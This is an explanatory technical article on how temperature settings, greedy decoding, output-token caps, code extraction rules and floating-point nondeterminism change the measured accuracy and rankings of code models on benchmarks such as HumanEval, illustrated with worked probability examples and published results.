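# How temperature zero and output-token limits affect the measured accuracy of instruction-tuned code models

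## How a code model produces an answer and how the answer is scored

A code model is a large language model that writes programs. It takes text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Researchers compare code models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with a rule for marking the answers. They usually publish each model's result as a single percentage.

An evaluation harness is the software that sends tasks to a model, extracts its answers and scores them. Whoever runs it must first choose settings, including the temperature and the output-token cap. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token, or piece of text, is. The cap is the most tokens the model may write before generation is cut off. Both settings can change the score, even though neither is a property of the model. Rydén, Schiller and colleagues (2024) varied temperature and a related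 sampling setting in *LLMSecCode*, a framework for testing secure coding, and saw performance change by more than 10%.

### From prompt to token

When a user asks a code model for a Python function, `strlen`, that returns the length of a string, a tokenizer first splits the request into tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes. OpenAI estimates that an English token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Code splits differently, partly because of its indentation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, reports that adding special tokens for runs of spaces made it possible to represent code with about 30% fewer tokens. The same output-token limit therefore allows different amounts of code on models with different tokenizers.

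Suppose the model has already written the function's header and the word `return`. It now computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which holds tens of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A small table can show the arithmetic for three candidate tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

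| Next token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.2 | Limit T → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `len` | 2 | 66.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| `sum` | 1 | 24.5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| `0` | 0 | 9.0% | 0.005% | 0% |

Dividing by 0.2 turns the scores into 10, 5 and 0. The first token was 2.7 times as likely as the second and is now 148 times as likely. Temperature changes the gaps between the scores but not their order. A temperature of zero would require dividing by zero, so software uses greedy decoding instead, which always takes the highest-scoring token. At any higher temperature, it samples, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities.

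A different token does not necessarily change the score. If the task is to return a string's length, `return sum(1 for c in string)` is unusual but correct, while `return 0` is correct only for the empty string.

Sampling at a low temperature is not the same as greedy decoding, because small chances of picking a token other than the most likely one add up over a program. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a program had 200 tokens and every choice looked like the one in the table, sampling at T = 0.2 would take the top token at every position only about 26% of the time, and sampling at T = 1 would almost never do so. Real code is more predictable than this at most positions (a closing bracket is often near certain),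 so the true figures would be higher.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but this doesn't always produce the most probable program, because a slightly less likely token early on may lead to a more probable program overall. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) note in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that finding the most probable sequence is computationally intractable.

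The same paper introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, to cut off the long tail of the vocabulary, where each token is very unlikely but together they are drawn too often. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. An older method, top-k, keeps the k most probable tokens. In the table at T = 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps `len` and `sum`, which together hold 91% of the probability, and rescales them to 73% and 27%. A top-k of 2 gives the same result. In general, top-p keeps more tokens when many continuations are plausible and fewer when one dominates, while top-k always keeps the same number.

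The effect of these filters depends on temperature. Chen and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.95, and for one of their models they found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best when only one program counts. If we apply that temperature to the table and then the top-p filter, only `len` remains, so the nominally random draw always selects it. With greedy decoding the filters have no effect, because they never remove the top token.

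### When generation stops

The software running the model appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and the cycle repeats. Generation can end when the model produces an end token, which marks a finished response, or when the output matches a stop sequence, a string that the evaluator listed in advance. Chen and colleagues stopped Codex whenever a new line began with `def`, `class`, `if`, `print` or a comment sign, because otherwise the model went on to write further functions. Generation also ends when the response reaches the output-token cap, even in the middle of a line.

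Evaluators cap output because each token costs money and takes time to generate, the first two reasons OpenAI gives for limiting output. The cap only cuts off the answer at the limit and does not make the model more concise, as an instruction to be brief might. Reasoning models write thinking tokens before the answer, and these usually count against the cap too. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), which tests how models learn unfamiliar programming interfaces, allowed most models 2,048 tokens per answer and the one reasoning model 8,192.

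Commercial services include a field with each response, called the stop reason, that records how the response ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a documentation page for its Claude models, lists `end_turn` for a natural finish and `max_tokens` for a response that reached the cap. OpenAI uses `stop` and `length`, although `stop` also covers responses ended by a stop sequence. An evaluator who keeps this field can compute the truncation rate, the share of responses that the cap cut off. Without it, the evaluator can't tell from the results whether a program failed because it was cut off or because it was wrong.

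### What instruction tuning adds

Developers of open models often release both a base version and an instruction-tuned version. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* that a base model has learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training on pairs of instructions and responses so that it answers requests. The harness has to wrap each task in the model's chat template, a set of special markers that show where the instruction ends and the response should begin. Each model family has its own template.

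Given the header of `strlen`, a base model continues with the body. An instruction-tuned model tends to reply as if to a person. The sample response for `strlen` in Rydén and colleagues' paper has a line introducing the code, the code itself between code fences (lines of three backticks that mark a block as code), and more than fifty words on what the function does, although the function's body is a single line.

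In *Babbling Suppression*, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) had ten small models write the functions of a standard benchmark in Python and Java, with a cap of 1,000 tokens. Reference solutions take about 100 to 200 tokens. Several models finished a correct solution early and then kept generating usage examples, tests, alternative implementations or nonsense. CodeLlama-7B often ran to around 1,000 tokens in Python but not in Java, while Phi4-4B did so in Java but not in Python. In *Towards Green AI* (2026), the cap practically set the length of Deepseek-6.7B's responses, which averaged 300 tokens under a cap of 300 and 1,989 under a cap of 2,000.

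Instruction tuning does not explain all of this, since Codex needed its stop sequences even without such tuning. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three models arithmetic problems and instructed them to output only the final number. The base model almost never did, one instruction-tuned model always did, and the other did so in just under 60% of cases. Tuning therefore makes it possible to request a format but does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Grover also found that the accuracy of the two tuned models barely changed between greedy decoding and a temperature of 1, while the base model's fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. This only hints that tuned models are less sensitive to temperature, because the test covered three unrelated models and no code.

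### Getting the code out

A response that begins with a sentence of prose cannot be run as code, so the harness has to extract the code first. Rydén and colleagues take the first code block and, if they find none, test the entire response. *NovelAPIBench* takes the longest Python block that parses, with several fallbacks, and treats a response without usable code as empty. If a response gives a quick solution and then a longer, better one, only the *NovelAPIBench* rule scores the better one. One of its fallbacks is to try parsing a block with no closing fence, which occurs when the output-token limit cuts a response off inside the code.

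The method used to extract code from a model's output can change which model scores higher. *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on translating programs from one language to another and applied four extraction methods to the outputs. Removing only the code fences gave Codestral, a model trained for code, a score of 23.68% and Dolphin-Mixtral, a general model, 24.43%. Judging line by line whether text was code raised Codestral to 56.29% and Dolphin-Mixtral to 27.53%. Llama 3 scored 17.91% under the line-by-line method and zero under a rule that required code straight after an opening fence. These are older models running locally with compressed weights, and current commercial models would probably show smaller gaps.

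*Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) reports a smaller gap. Dream 7B initially scored about 8% below its published result on one benchmark because its answers were scored with the code fences still in place. Extracting the code reduced the difference to less than 2%.

### Tests and pass@1

Evaluators usually score the extracted program by running it. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, the benchmark behind several of the results above, for this purpose. It has 164 Python tasks, each with a function header, a description and a set of tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per task. The harness runs every program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents faulty or malicious code from doing damage, and counts a program as correct only if it passes all the tests for its task. Other evaluators use an external judge. For *Beyond Pass Rate*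 (2026), a script submitted each program to the programming site LeetCode and recorded the site's verdict.

The standard measure is pass@1, the probability that one generated program passes all of a task's tests. It belongs to a family called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate n programs for a task, count the c correct ones and compute

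pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k programs contains no correct one. For k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n, the plain share of correct programs, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. As He and colleagues point out, larger values of k do not match ordinary use, in which a coding assistant has to return a single answer.

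Greedy decoding changes what pass@1 measures. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval tasks on which a single sample from Codex passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With sampling, the expected pass@1 over the three is about 36%. Greedy decoding produces one program per task, which always passes or always fails, apart from the small variation that remains at temperature zero. The score on these tasks can therefore only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Averaging over many tasks makes the possible scores closer together, but the greedy score still describes one particular program per task rather than the model's typical output.

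The score also depends on the tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many stricter tests to HumanEval, and pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%.

### Scoring security

A program can pass every test and still be open to attack, so benchmarks of secure code add a second check. Some attack the program, and many use a static scanner, which compares source code with known insecure patterns without running it. The scanner in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) has 189 rules for 50 types of weakness. On hand-labelled programs, 96% of its alarms were correct and it caught 79% of the insecure programs. Other scanners miss far more. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a test on GitHub Copilot code in which the scanner CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and human reviewers found it in 73.84%.

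The secure rate is the share of generated programs judged free of a known kind of vulnerability. Bhatt and colleagues count a test case as passed when the response contains no insecure practice, so a response with no code passes. Benchmarks differ, however, in which responses they include in the rate.

*TOSSS* (2026) compares 15 secure-coding benchmarks and reports that secure code generation is the most common task. The model writes or completes code in which it could easily introduce a known weakness, as in the 98 scenarios of the *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which come from Alibaba's production software.

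Vulnerability-detection benchmarks test whether a model can determine if existing code has a flaw and, often, which one. The model's answers are scored against known labels. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites evidence that models do substantially worse on flaws from real repositories than on synthetic examples.

In a penetration-test benchmark, the model uses security tools to try to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. It earns credit for stages such as scanning the network, getting in and gaining administrator rights. One attempt can take dozens of requests, each with its own temperature and output-token limit, so a single truncated command near the start may make the model fail every stage that depends on it.

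## Why evaluators set temperature to zero

The first evaluators of code models used temperatures above zero. In 2021 Chen and colleagues chose the temperature to suit the metric. On a Codex model with 679 million parameters, 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100 of the temperatures they tried. Pass@100 needs only one correct program out of 100, so varied programs help even if more of them are wrong. With only one attempt, as in pass@1, it works better to stay close to the likely tokens.

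*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the first published comparison on HumanEval, also reports other developers' models at the best temperature tried. The GPT-Neo result is the best from temperatures of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the GPT-J result is the best from 0.2 and 0.8. The paper therefore compares models at different temperatures. Choosing the temperature after seeing the scores slightly inflates every model's result.

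Later work confirmed that no single temperature suits every purpose. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found that a temperature of 0.8 was too high for a 2.7-billion-parameter model's pass@100, and recommended tuning the temperature for each model size and use. *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) tuned prompts and temperature together for Codex. The combination that was best for pass@1 scored 16.1 points below the best at pass@10 and 42.68 points below the best at pass@100, although some of that gap may come from the prompts.

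Tuning of this kind requires generating many programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* followed Chen and colleagues' method and generated 200 programs per task at each of four temperatures, or 131,200 programs per model. It also ran each model once with greedy decoding, which takes 164 programs, and labeled that score pass@1 with an asterisk. It tested GPT-4 only with greedy decoding because of "time and cost constraints". Most evaluations used a single output per example by the time Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed common practice in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*.

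### The reasons evaluators give

Generating one program per task saves compute, but this doesn't require setting temperature to zero, because sampling a program takes about as much compute as generating one greedily. With one sampled program per task, the benchmark pass rate is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the model's average pass rate at that temperature. Greedy decoding removes this sampling noise, so the case for it depends on how much that helps evaluators.

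Setting temperature to zero makes an evaluation more repeatable. *EVALOOOP* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses greedy decoding for its "superior reproducibility". Another team can rerun the evaluation and expect nearly the same score, with any variation coming from hardware and serving software. This makes it much easier to tell whether a change to the harness affected the results. If the model runs locally, an evaluator can in principle make sampling repeatable too, by fixing the random seed, the number from which the software derives its random draws.

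Consistency is appealing in vulnerability detection because a developer who scans the same file twice expects the same verdict. But papers in that field also use "consistency" to mean reaching the same verdict after small edits, such as renaming a variable. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) cites an earlier study that found "significant non-robustness" in GPT-4 and PaLM2. Renaming functions or variables could lead to wrong answers in 26% of cases, and adding library functions could do so in 17%. Temperature zero fixes the verdict only for identical text, so it cannot guarantee the same verdict after such edits.

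Greedy decoding can exaggerate this kind of inconsistency. If renaming a variable lowers the probability of the correct verdict from 51% to 49%, the expected score on that file falls by two percentage points with sampling, but from 100% to zero with greedy decoding.

Evaluators also set temperature to zero to make comparisons fair. Song and colleagues write that for mathematics and coding "greedy generation is preferred to ensure fair comparisons". In their experiments on HumanEval, the best and worst of 128 sampled runs of the same model differed by between 11 and 27.5 points, so an evaluator who ran a favoured model several times and published the best run could easily move it up a ranking. Greedy decoding prevents this, but the score still depends on whether the one program the model produces for each task happens to be a good one. Averaging over many samples addresses both problems, and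 Song and colleagues note that researchers adopted repeated sampling and pass@k on HumanEval for this reason.

The last common reason is the belief that the most likely token in code is often the best one. Fang and colleagues suggest that this is because strict rules of syntax and meaning create a "more constrained solution space". This is plausible for single tokens, since most of the vocabulary is wrong after, for example, an opening bracket in Python.

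The argument that code has one best answer is much less convincing for whole programs. Chen and colleagues gave up comparing generated code with a reference text because of the "large and complex space of programs functionally equivalent to a reference solution". If code had one best answer, comparing texts would have worked. Song and colleagues' results are also evidence against the argument, because benchmarks with constrained answers, such as multiple-choice questions, gave similar scores with greedy decoding and sampling, while code generation was among the tasks that sampling affected most. A plausible explanation is that a task has many correct programs, but a single bad token can break any of them.

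### What the comparisons found

In the most direct comparison, Song and colleagues tested seven models on HumanEval, once with greedy decoding and 128 times with sampling at a temperature of 1 and no top-p filter.

| Model | Greedy pass@1 | Average sampled pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5% | 31.8% |
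| Yi-1.5-9B | 55.5% | 36.4% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 25.9% |

Every model scored higher with greedy decoding than with sampling, by 5.5 points for GPT-4-Turbo and 26.7 for Llama-3-8B. The ranking also changed, with Llama-3-8B above both of the smaller Yi models under greedy decoding but below them under sampling. When two more small Qwen2 models were included, four of the 36 pairs of models swapped places. Song and colleagues report this using Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. Its value here was 0.778.

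Results differed on other kinds of task. On multiple-choice questions, the gap was three points or less for every model, and Llama-3-8B did better with sampling. Most models also did slightly better with sampling on AlpacaEval, a set of fairly simple open-ended requests. On WildBench, a collection of real user requests, sampling lowered Llama-3-8B's score on coding and debugging from 24.1 to 16.0 but barely changed its score on creative tasks (42.2 and 42.4).

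A temperature of 1 without any filter is a harsh setting for code, so these results do not show that greedy decoding beats sampling in general. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* compared greedy decoding with the best of its four temperatures, which was 0.2 for most models, and found much smaller gaps. For most of the open models, the two scores on the original HumanEval tests were within two percentage points of each other, and for some the sampled score was higher. CodeLlama-34B, for example, scored 51.8% with greedy decoding and 52.0% with sampling.

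WizardCoder-CodeLlama is an exception. It scored 73.2% with greedy decoding and only 61.6% with sampling, while Phind-CodeLlama, a model of the same size, scored 71.3% and 71.6%. WizardCoder therefore leads by about two points with greedy decoding but trails by ten with sampling. On the paper's additional, stricter tests, Phind leads with both methods.

In Song and colleagues' HumanEval data, the reported spread between sampled runs for four of the seven models is larger than independent draws on 164 tasks could produce. The standard deviation for Yi-1.5-9B is 4.92 points, but the theoretical maximum at its average score is about 3.8. Something other than token sampling may have varied between the runs, so the exact size of the gaps may not be reliable.

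Fang and colleagues used a different kind of test and found almost no gap between greedy decoding and sampling. In *EVALOOOP*, a model writes a program for a short Python task. If the program passes the tests, the same model describes it in words, and that description becomes the next task. The loop continues until a program fails or the model completes ten rounds. Across 13 models and five runs, models sustained an average of 6.38 loops with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling.

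The average over 13 models probably hides changes that differ from model to model. Fang and colleagues give no sampling temperature for this comparison, but they also tested the same models at four temperatures, using a related score that gives extra weight to long runs. Moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.8 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 2.640 to 1.246 and Codestral-22B's from 5.443 to 4.734. The score of the strongest model, Qwen3-235B, barely changed (7.689 and 7.686), and o4-mini's rose from 7.317 to 7.431. The ranking stayed almost the same because the weaker models, which lost the most, were already near the bottom.

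Neither measure is pass@1. A task ends at the first failure, so a small loss of accuracy per program compounds over ten rounds. Sustained loops should therefore be more sensitive to temperature than an ordinary benchmark score, so the stability of the strongest models is more impressive.

The third comparison comes from *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026), which examines how the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, affects generated code. The study combined four models, five system prompts, three ways of providing examples and two programming languages, and scored each combination by pass@1 at temperature 0, pass@1 at temperature 1 and pass@5 at temperature 1, for a total of 360 configurations. The tasks came from CoderEval, which has 230 problems in Java and 230 in Python.

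The study's tables can be used to compare temperatures, although the study was not designed for this. Each model has 30 pairs of pass@1 scores that differ only in temperature. Their averages are as follows.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 24.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23.2% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.1% | 29.5% |

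The smallest model did worse at temperature 1 in all 30 pairs. The loss was smaller for larger Qwen models, and GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, did better at temperature 1 in 23 of its 30 pairs. The ranking also depends on temperature. The largest Qwen model was just ahead of GPT-OSS-20B at temperature 0 but more than three points behind it at temperature 1, and the two smaller Qwen models swapped places.

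Cheng and Mastropaolo drew only one program per task for pass@1 at temperature 1, so chance alone could move a single score by up to about three points. Averaging 30 scores reduces this noise, but less than averaging 30 independent experiments would, because all the scores come from the same tasks. The paper's significance tests compare system prompts, not temperatures. The study also tested no temperature between 0 and 1, so it doesn't show whether GPT-OSS-20B would do as well at 0.2. GPT-OSS-20B is the only model outside the Qwen family, so its result could come from its training, its size or its reasoning before it answers.

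The size of the gap depends on both the sampling temperature and the model. At a temperature of 1, small models lose a lot of accuracy while strong models lose little. At 0.2, most models score about the same as with greedy decoding. Cases where two models swap places in the ranking matter more for a benchmark, and a simple example shows how they can arise.

### Why the ranking can reverse

In a hypothetical vulnerability-detection benchmark, models answer with one token, either "vulnerable" or "safe". Model A gives the right verdict a probability of 0.55 on every task. Model B gives it a probability of 0.95 on 80% of the tasks and 0.05 on the other 20%.

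With greedy decoding, Model A scores 100% because its probability of a correct answer, 0.55, is more than half on every task. Model B scores 80% because it is right only on the tasks where its probability is 0.95. With sampling at a temperature of 1, Model A's expected score is 55%, and Model B's is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, or 77%. Model A therefore leads by 20 points with greedy decoding but trails by 22 with sampling.

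Applying the temperature formula to these probabilities gives the scores in between.

| Temperature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 80% |
| Greedy | 100% | 80% |

Model A overtakes Model B only below a temperature of about 0.14, so an evaluator who used 0.2 to approximate zero would get the opposite ranking from one who used greedy decoding. A low temperature differs most from greedy decoding when a model gives two verdicts nearly equal probability, because the model then still has a large chance of returning the less likely one.

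Model A's perfect score still means that if someone asked it the same question thousands of times and took the majority verdict, the answer would almost always be right. For a one-token verdict, greedy decoding gives that majority verdict from a single request. But the score does not measure how narrow the majority is, and a user who gets one sampled answer will get the wrong verdict almost half the time.

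This link between greedy decoding and a majority vote disappears when the model writes a longer response. The verdict or program then depends on hundreds of earlier choices, and the greedy response may be quite unrepresentative. Song and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. A boy pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if each class he attends works out at more than $10. How many classes can he miss? Qwen2-7B gave the correct answer, four, with greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong.

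Song and colleagues take this as a sign that sampling can harm reasoning, but the greedy response also reasons incorrectly. It calculates that each class costs $6, then subtracts that six from the ten classes. The correct method is to divide $60 by $10 to find the number of classes he must attend, which also happens to be six. A benchmark that used only greedy decoding would record full marks for a question that the model usually gets wrong and got right here by accident.

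### The most likely program

Greedy decoding produces the most probable output when the output is a one-token verdict, but not always when it is a program. For programs, the greedy output can differ greatly from the most probable one. Some researchers omit this qualification, including Cheng and Mastropaolo, who write that greedy decoding produces the "single highest-probability solution".

Suppose the model can start the body of the string-length function in two ways. It writes `count`, which begins a loop that counts the characters, with a probability of 0.6, and `return` with a probability of 0.4. The loop can have many different variable names and layouts, and the most likely version has a probability of only 0.3 after `count`. After `return`, the model completes the line with `len(string)` with a probability of 0.9.

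Greedy decoding chooses `count` because 0.6 is more than 0.4. Even if it then finds the most likely version of the loop, that whole program has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The program it passed over has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, twice as high. Greedy decoding compares only the next tokens, so it cannot account for the way the probability behind `count` later splits among many similar programs.

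The most likely program may also not be the best one. Chen and colleagues generated many programs for each task and tried to pick one without running the tests. Picking the program with the highest total log-probability, meaning the most likely of those generated, could do slightly worse than picking at random. One probable reason is that each extra token lowers the total, so this rule favours short programs whether or not they are complete. Picking by the average log-probability per token removes most of that advantage, and it did better than chance. For a version of Codex further trained on correct functions, it raised the share of solved tasks from 37.7% with a single sample to 44.5%.

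### Which quantity to measure

The right measurement depends on how people will use the model. If a company runs a model at temperature zero to check every change to its code, the greedy score is the relevant one, because its developers will see only the greedy verdict. Model A would be the better choice for that company, provided that its tasks resemble the benchmark and the probabilities hold up. With a margin of only 0.55 to 0.45, a small departure from either condition could change which model is better.

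Greedy decoding is also the sensible choice for checking the harness. If an evaluator changes how the harness extracts code and the score moves, the cause is much easier to trace when the generated programs have stayed the same.

For a coding assistant that samples its answers, the relevant score is the average pass@1 at the temperature the assistant uses. A greedy score can be higher than this average, as it was for every model in Song and colleagues' HumanEval results, or lower, as it mostly was for GPT-OSS-20B. Even one sample per task at the assistant's temperature estimates the average, though several samples give a better estimate. The label pass@1 can refer to either the greedy or the sampled score, as it does in Cheng and Mastropaolo's paper, so readers who compare results across papers have to check the temperature too.

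Pass@k at a higher temperature is the better measure for tools that generate many programs, test them all and keep one that passes. The same version of Codex that solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample solved 77.5% when it had 100 samples per problem and only one had to pass. Greedy decoding would be useless here because it would produce essentially the same program 100 times.

Security is another reason to test more than the greedy output, because rare failures can matter more than typical ones. Suppose a model writes a database query with an injection flaw in 10% of its samples for a common request, but writes a safe query under greedy decoding. It would get full marks on that task in a benchmark that uses only greedy decoding. But if ten developers independently send the request to an assistant that samples from the model, the chance that at least one receives a flawed query is 1 −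 0.9^10, or about 65%.

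## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

Temperature zero removes the random draw from decoding, but the token scores for the same prompt can still differ very slightly between requests. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference can change which one scores highest. Greedy decoding then picks a different token, and the model continues the program from a different prefix.

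### How the order of addition changes a score

Models do their arithmetic in floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. The order of addition changes the total by 10.

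*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run models. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives about 1.008, while adding 0.0016 to 1 and then 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result here, and when order does change a result, the difference is far smaller. The model computes each token's score through a long series of such sums, many with thousands of terms.

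The order of addition changes because of how graphics processors (GPUs) divide work. Serving software groups requests from different users into a batch and runs the batch through the model. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, many cores would otherwise be idle, so the kernel (the GPU program for one operation, such as multiplying matrices) may split each sum between several cores and then add their partial results. This groups the terms differently, so the rounding differs.

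*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the varying output to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, which depends on how busy the server is. The post disputes the popular explanation that the GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order. It includes a test that multiplies the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and gets identical bits every time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also produce exactly the same output, but a user controls only one request in the batch.

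Hardware can also affect the output. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. GPUs that share a model must combine their partial results, and token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two. An evaluator who reruns a published benchmark on different machines may therefore get different programs, even with the same model and settings.

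### How a near-tie flips

Whether a shift in the scores matters depends on how far ahead the top token is. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, write this as an exact condition. Suppose token a has the highest score, z_a, and rounding changes the scores of a and b by d_a and d_b. Token b overtakes a when

d_b − d_a > z_a − z_b

In the earlier table, `len` had a score of 2 and `sum` a score of 1, so rounding would have to close a gap of 1. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, in BF16 and in another 16-bit format, FP16, and found that a typical score differed by about 0.026 between the two. A shift that small could never put `sum` ahead of `len`, but it could easily reverse a gap of 0.01, where two tokens are almost equally probable.

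Their measurements fit this account closely. TinyLlama's two outputs differed on 59 of 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. At the token where the outputs first differed, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the two scores were exactly equal in BF16. Where the outputs agreed, the median gap at the positions used for comparison was 5.9.

No temperature setting can fix this. Du and colleagues also multiplied all the scores by a constant before picking the highest, which is what a lower temperature does. Agreement did not improve, because the order of the scores stays the same.

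A single different token can change everything that follows, because the model computes the scores for each new token from the text so far. Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens each. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

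That example is a single prompt for prose. Prose usually allows more equally good continuations than code, but code output is not clearly more stable. When Du and colleagues switched TinyLlama between the two formats, its output changed on 64% of the HumanEval tasks they tried and 70% of those from MBPP, another set of Python tasks, compared with 59% of the mathematics problems.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a server handling six new requests per second. In the 80 requests they plot, the two outputs usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs matched for few tokens, if any, before differing again, so the change usually went beyond a single word.

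Rounding differences are more likely to change a longer output. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of changing, a 100-token function would change in about 10% of runs and a 5,000-token response in more than 99%. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they write long responses. Yuan and colleagues measured how much response length varied across the 12 configurations on the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming tasks. The average standard deviation was about 5,500 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and about eight tokens for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason first.

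### Making the order fixed

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels to be batch-invariant, which means that the batch size no longer affects the order of addition. The hardest operation to fix is attention, which combines information from all the earlier tokens. If there are 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split them into four groups of 250 to use four cores, and into a different number of groups when the server is busier. The batch-invariant kernel keeps the group size fixed. If that size is 256, it always makes three groups of 256 and puts the remaining 232 tokens in a fourth. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical.

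Batch-invariant inference is slower. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short responses. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced that to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for the two better-optimised attention backends of SGLang, a competing engine, and recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

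One request that requires deterministic output can also slow down other users' requests. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests, and about 415 when one of the 11 required deterministic output, because the whole batch had to use slower kernels. Their system generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in fixed-size windows, where the order of addition is always the same. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and the checking adds work only for requests that require deterministic output.

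By late 2026 both vLLM and SGLang offered deterministic modes, but neither turned them on by default. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as a beta and lists the models its developers have tested it on, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, which an operator enables when starting the server. Both modes also work for sampling with a fixed seed.

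The modes do not yet work equally well for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts alone and in batches of different sizes and counted how often all the token scores matched exactly. The results below are for the attention backend that both engines use by default on the test GPU.

| Engine and mode | Llama 3.1 8B, matches out of 296 | Gemma 3 4B, matches out of 296 |
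|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 | 193 |
| SGLang, default | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 | 206 |

Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so its failures are less surprising. The test is also strict, because it counts a difference in the last bit of one score as a mismatch even if the top token stays the same. Qin and colleagues found further mismatches when they varied how the engine split up the prompt or reused stored results from an earlier request. The engine they built to avoid all of these mismatches passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than either engine's default mode.

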